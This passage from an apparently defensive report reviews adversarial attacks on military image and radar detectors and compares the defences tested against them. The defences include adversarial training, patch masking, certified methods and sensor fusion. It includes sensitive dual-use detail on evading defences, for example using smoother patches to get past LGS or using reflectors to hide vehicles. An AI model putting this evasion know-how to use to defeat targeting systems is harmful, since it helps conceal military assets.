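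Even when the opponent is also responsible, the force that uses the detector must monitor it and step in if it starts to endanger civilians. Kwik limits this responsibility to tricks that the force could foresee and identify. Researchers have published attacks on image models for more than a decade, so an armed force can foresee that someone will try one, although it may be unable to identify a particular pattern in time. A commander who orders a strike based only on a detector's label, when there was time to have someone look at the image, would therefore have difficulty blaming the opponent for the whole error.

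## Tests of defences: retraining, pattern detection and a second sensor

An armed force can retrain a detector, filter images before they reach it, or check its results with another sensor. The hardest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs a new pattern to evade it. Many defences that stop older patterns do badly in this test. A defence can also make the detector less accurate on ordinary images, which means more errors even when nobody attacks.

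### Retraining after an attack

Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest response in a simulation of synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar pulses sent by a moving aircraft or satellite. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, using real radar images of the vehicles pasted onto larger backgrounds. They then simulated a foot-wide corner reflector at the centre of each vehicle. A corner reflector is a metal shape that bounces radar pulses back to the sensor and appears as a bright spot.

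The reflectors lowered mAP from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector to recognise vehicles with a reflector at their centre raised mAP to 56.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the retrained detector's mAP on vehicles without reflectors, so it may have become worse at detecting them. They also didn't move the reflectors after retraining, as an opponent who knew about the retraining might. They expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, could cover a vehicle completely. Retraining wouldn't help in that case, because the image would contain no trace of the vehicle.

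Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide because they attract attention and retraining can undo their effect.

They argue more generally that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining against a known example is easy. The radar result supports this for one fixed disguise, but it doesn't address Schuyler Moore's complaint about the tyres on bombers, which was that an enemy can change a disguise faster than an armed force can adapt its model.

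### Training on attacks in advance

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce its average error on a set of images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

minimise, over θ, the average of [the largest J(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ]

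As in the theory section, J measures the error on image x with correct answer y, and δ is the attacker's pattern. The computer can't find the worst pattern exactly, so it approximates it with a few gradient steps, updates the weights, and repeats.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a Faster R-CNN detector on 118,287 everyday photographs. Li, Zhu and colleagues gave each object a 50% chance of carrying a small computed patch, and covered the whole image with a faint pattern of at most 4 brightness steps. They placed the patches randomly because the detector might otherwise learn to infer the position of an object's box from its patch.

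They tested the detector on images of people, against attackers with full access to it. The training lowered average precision on ordinary photographs only from 96.2 to 95.4, and raised it against patches from 37.3 to 77.6. The gain was even larger against clothing covered in computed patterns, tested on rendered 3D figures. The undefended detector missed nearly everyone, with an average precision below 1, while the trained one reached 60.2 for one type of clothing and 56.4 for another.

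Of the defences compared here, this one performed best against adaptive attacks, but the protection was uneven. When the team trained FCOS, a one-stage detector, the second type of clothing still reduced its average precision to 26. A transformer detector scored only 17 against the first type.

The choice of training attacks also matters. An earlier method that trained only on faint patterns over the whole image lowered FCOS's average precision against patches from 54 to 30. Training on larger patches didn't reliably help either. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patches, Faster R-CNN's score against patches fell from 78 to 63. They suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the network to learn from what remains.

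Other evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy is usually greater than 0.8 points. The earlier training schemes reviewed in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* all reduced accuracy. RobustDet, a detector redesigned to resist attacks, did better than those schemes, but its mAP was at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares image classifiers trained to resist very faint changes with a leading ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier labelled about 94% of clean images correctly, and the resistant ones 50% to 84%.

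### Training with few aerial images

Armed forces may have only a few hundred labelled images from a particular camera or region. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied this problem with 843 images of the side street from the Adelaide trial, using 780 for training. Their adversarial training was unstable and gave poor results in every condition.

Their own method trains the detector without computed attacks. They put patches of random colours on the cars in the training images and blacked out everything else, so that the detector couldn't rely on the background. The detector at first learned to report anything that wasn't black, so it made many false reports on ordinary images. A final round of training that included the original images corrected this.

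The table compares the method with ordinary retraining on the same street. The figures are the detector's average scores for real cars, and the detector usually reports a car only if it scores at least 0.5. The unaware attacker designed a patch using the original public model, while the aware attacker had access to the defended model.

| Test | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
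| Fixed camera, unaware attacker | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Fixed camera, aware attacker | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Fixed camera, printed patch, unaware attacker | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone, unaware attacker | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone, aware attacker | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch, unaware attacker | 0.23 | 0.59 |

In the street and drone tests, the defence raised the score under attack well above the threshold but lowered the average score for unmarked cars by 0.04. The drop was much larger for the toy cars, which the team used to study motion blur. Blurred cars looked different from the sharp ones in training, and a detector that has learned to ignore the background has fewer other cues for recognising them.

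The result against an attacker who knows about the defence is weaker than it appears in the table. Wang, Lau and colleagues also tried other versions of the attack, and the best lowered the average score to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. They didn't print any patches designed with knowledge of the defence.

In the same test, ordinary retraining left the cars with an average score of only 0.14 under the aware attack, but average precision was still 95 out of 100, compared with 97 for ARMOR. The patched cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the street, so an operator could have recovered most of them by lowering the threshold, with few extra false positives. Much of the gain in average precision came from adding simulated weather to the training images. Without it, average precision under attack was 27.

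A lower threshold is therefore a serious alternative when a detector monitors one familiar place. It would probably do worse in a wide search, because many unfamiliar objects might also score 0.14.

### Finding and masking patches

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and clean the image first. They look for areas that seem to contain a patch, then blur or paint over them. This approach looks promising because Van Etten found that patches can be easier to detect than vehicles.

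*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against 13 kinds of attack on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images of people with patches. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 31. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76. PAD took around 30 seconds per image, so one minute of drone video at 30 frames per second would take about 15 hours to process.

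These figures come from tests in which the attackers didn't know about the defences. Li and colleagues tested several of the same defences against attackers who knew about them. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people in both studies.

| Defence | No attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 46 | 37 |
| LGS | 96 | 81 | 24 |
| NAPGuard | 96 | 86 | 47 |
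| AD-YOLO | 90 | 73 | 39 |
| SAC | 96 | 66 | 57 |
| Jedi | 92 | 68 | 64 |
| PBCAT training | 95 | Not tested | 78 |

The middle column comes from Zheng and colleagues and the other two from Li and colleagues. The two studies used different patches and images, which may explain why the undefended detector's results differ by 9 points. The gaps for LGS, NAPGuard and AD-YOLO are much larger. With LGS, the detector did worse against an aware attacker than with no defence.

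LGS looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and Zheng and colleagues explain that an attacker can evade it by designing a smoother patch. Jedi looks for areas of unusually dense information, which patches seem to need, so an attacker who removes it also weakens the attack. In Zheng and colleagues' own adaptive tests, PAD held up relatively well, partly because it uses a large, complex model that is difficult to attack. They found SAC easy to bypass, but it lost fairly little in the comparison above, perhaps because the two groups attacked it in different ways.

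PAD did poorly on aerial images. In an example from the ARMOR tests, it located only one of two patches on car roofs, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had masked. A camera overhead sees mostly the car's roof, so masking the patch may hide the car almost as well as the patch did. Wang, Lau and colleagues add that construction sites and other clutter can make a smooth patch look ordinary. Their PAD test used patches designed against the retrained detector but not against PAD, so an attacker who also designed patches against PAD might do better.

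Zheng and colleagues also used a phone to photograph 30 printed patches from 3 to 9 metres away. Most of the defences that had worked well on digital patches also worked on these photographs, but PAD often mistook people for patches and erased them from the image. A defence that made the same mistake with vehicles would cause false negatives even without an attack.

Patches that look like natural pictures are harder to remove. In the detailed comparison, programs raised average precision by at most 14 points against them, compared with up to 43 against ordinary patches. But the natural-looking patches were weak attacks, since detectors with no defence still had an average precision above 70. An attacker may therefore have to accept a weaker attack to keep software from finding the patch.

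Van Etten left open how many patterns a defender needs to collect. Zheng and colleagues retrained three programs on a more varied set of patches, then tested them on two kinds of clothing pattern that weren't in the set. How much this helped depended on the program. For one kind of pattern, SAC's average precision rose from 4 to 71, but AD-YOLO's rose only from 18 to 22.

### Defences with a proven guarantee

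A few defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can hide certain objects, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of an image, each with a different part blanked out, and combines the results. If the blanked-out part of one copy covers the whole patch but leaves enough of the object to detect, the patch can't prevent that detection.

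The proof requires limits on the number and size of the patches, but an opponent with 50 tanks in a vehicle park can put a patch on each. The number of possible mask combinations rises quickly with the number of patches. If 100 masks cover every place where one patch could be, two patches could require any of 4,950 pairs of masks, and three could require any of 161,700 combinations.

In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet reached an average precision of 87 on YOLOv3 against a single patch and ObjectSeeker reached 69, but of the two, only ObjectSeeker has a provable guarantee. These scores come from one published attack, so they don't show how many people ObjectSeeker is proven to detect whatever patch is used. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks, so an opponent could still create false targets.

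Randomised smoothing, which combines the detector's results on many noisy copies of an image, can provide guarantees against faint changes to the whole image. According to Wang, Lau and colleagues, it requires running the detector thousands of times per frame. In their test, even a patch of random colours reduced the average score from 0.91 to 0.46.

Developers can also use caps to limit the damage from floods of false boxes. Gu and colleagues distinguish a cap on the boxes that enter a computationally intensive step from a cap on the results that leave it. Only the first cap limits computation. Like the 300-object limit described earlier, either cap may discard real tanks.

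### Searching at several image scales

Because printed patterns lose their effect with altitude, Zhang and colleagues propose searching each image at several sizes, ideally with a separate model for each, and combining the results. They think a pattern is extremely unlikely to work at every scale. If it fails at only some scales, the conflicting results could still prompt a person to look at the image.

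They didn't test this defence, and no figures exist for how much it reduces accuracy or how well it works against an attacker who knows about it. The best evidence for it is the digital test by Hartnett and colleagues, in which shrinking a patch by about a tenth removed its effect. But that patch was designed for one size. An attacker who expected several scales could average over them when computing the pattern, though this would probably make the pattern larger or more conspicuous.

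The defence also requires an image with more detail than the detector needs. A tank that covers 23 by 12 pixels in a satellite image would cover about 12 by 6 at half size, and the detector might miss it even without a pattern on it. Enlarging the image adds no information. If the software reports anything found at any scale, it will also report the false positives from every scale.

A defender can also make an attacker's knowledge out of date by changing the model or scrambling its input. In tests on small photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided the training data among three models, so that two could stay in reserve in case the first leaked. Each model was weaker because it had learned from less data. Under a black-box attack, the three models' accuracy was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. Shuffling the pixels in a secret order made attacks much less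 effective but reduced normal accuracy by 20%.

### Attacks on radar and infrared

A radar image shows how strongly each surface reflects radar pulses, which depends on the surface's shape and material. A painted pattern barely changes either, so it doesn't fool radar. To alter the image physically, an opponent has to add or remove reflections or transmit a signal.

Researchers have successfully attacked radar image classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues found only digital attacks when they reviewed the published work in 2022. Those classifiers were also easy to study because they received cropped images with one vehicle in the centre. The reflector test used a full detector and a disguise that someone could build, but the team simulated the reflectors.

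An opponent with a transmitter can record and replay the radar's signal to insert noise or false objects into the image, which may deceive analysts as well as software. The opponent must track the sensor accurately to do this. Zhang and colleagues don't count the attack as a weakness introduced by AI, because it exploits the way radar works.

The infrared attack by van Lier and colleagues was digital. A physical attack on a thermal camera would have to change the pattern of heat on a vehicle, for example with insulation or small heaters.

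### What several sensors add

Zhang and colleagues expected a combination of sensors to defeat computed patterns because each known attack worked on only one kind of sensor. That is less certain now that the 2026 attack in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* has fooled detectors that combine visible and infrared images. Radar is a better addition to a camera than infrared for this purpose, because radar and cameras measure such different things.

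The simplest way to combine the sensors' results is a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, based on a fatal accident in 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck a pedestrian walking her bicycle across the road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software seems to have relied on individual sensors' detections as they arrived, rather than combining them by vote. In RAND's reading of the accident report, two of the three sensors failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

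A person pushing a bicycle was unusual input for several of the car's sensors at once, even though nobody had attacked the car. A tank under a tree could cause the same problem for a camera and an infrared sensor.

The software also discarded the pedestrian's previous positions each time it changed her classification, which it did at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. It therefore couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. US accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

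The accident is stronger evidence for keeping tracks of objects than it is against voting, because nobody tested a vote on the car's recordings. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a military system keep a record of each object and match new detections to those records by location, whatever their labels. If a pattern makes a tank appear as a truck in one image and as an unknown object in the next, the system would still have a single record of it, and an analyst could ask why the label keeps changing.

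### Requiring agreement or accepting any one sensor

Suppose we add a radar detector to the camera detector in the previous section's search of 1,000,000 image tiles. The camera detector finds 90% of the 20 targets and makes 100 false alerts, while the radar detector finds 80% and makes 200 false alerts. The table shows the results of using both if their errors are independent. All figures are invented.

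| | Both sensors must agree | Either sensor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found, no attack | 14.4 | 19.6 |
| False alerts, no attack | Almost none | 300 |
| Targets found if a pattern halves the camera's recall | 7.2 | 17.8 |
| False alerts if an opponent adds 900 false objects for the camera | Almost none | 1,200 |

Requiring both sensors to agree on a detection makes hiding easier, since the opponent only has to fool one of them. It also misses more than a quarter of the targets even without an attack. Accepting a detection from either sensor makes hiding much harder but lets through many false detections from whichever sensor is easier to fool. With three sensors and a majority vote, an opponent would have to fool two of them to hide a target or create a false one.

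In practice, the two sensors' errors are unlikely to be independent. A printed sheet that fools a camera would probably be invisible to radar, but a metal decoy could appear in both images. Two satellites may also pass hours apart, and if a launcher drives away between passes, a rule that requires both to detect it in the same place will discard a correct detection.

An armed force could let any one sensor direct another to take a closer look, but require the sensors to agree before it passes a target to a strike cell. Analysts who estimate the size of an enemy force should be wary of requiring agreement, because it would make their counts too low.

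### How armed forces test for these attacks

The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that the Air Force have a red team, a group that plays the enemy, look for ways to deceive a model when testing it. Developers can then train the model against those attacks, and testers can include them in formal trials. The advice treats computer security as the first line of defence but warns that an enemy can use camouflage and deception without entering any network.

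It also recommends software that monitors a model during operations and responds if performance drops. Testers would make the model fail on purpose and check that the monitor detects the failure. To catch attacks that hide targets, an armed force could park friendly vehicles at known locations, some carrying patterns, and regularly check whether the detector reports them.

A January 2023 Pentagon directive requires the department's operational testing office to evaluate whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it oversees have been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The rule may not cover a detector that only supplies analysts with information, even if its reports later lead to a strike.

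DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the GARD programme, which developed defences against deception and tools for testing them. Its SABER programme set out to build a red team for AI on the battlefield.

Tests on images don't cover an intruder inside the network. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that someone with access to the system could flood its output with false positives. They say such attacks are often more practical than computed patterns, if the attacker can get in. Neither retraining nor a patch filter would help if the intruder added the false targets after the detector had run.

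Zhang and colleagues advise the Defense Department to reproduce published attacks in simulations or outdoors. When they tried this themselves, they couldn't get some of the attacks to work, and they suspected that the original papers had shown only the best examples. Published success rates therefore can't replace testing an attack on the detector in service, with its own sensor, threshold and operators.
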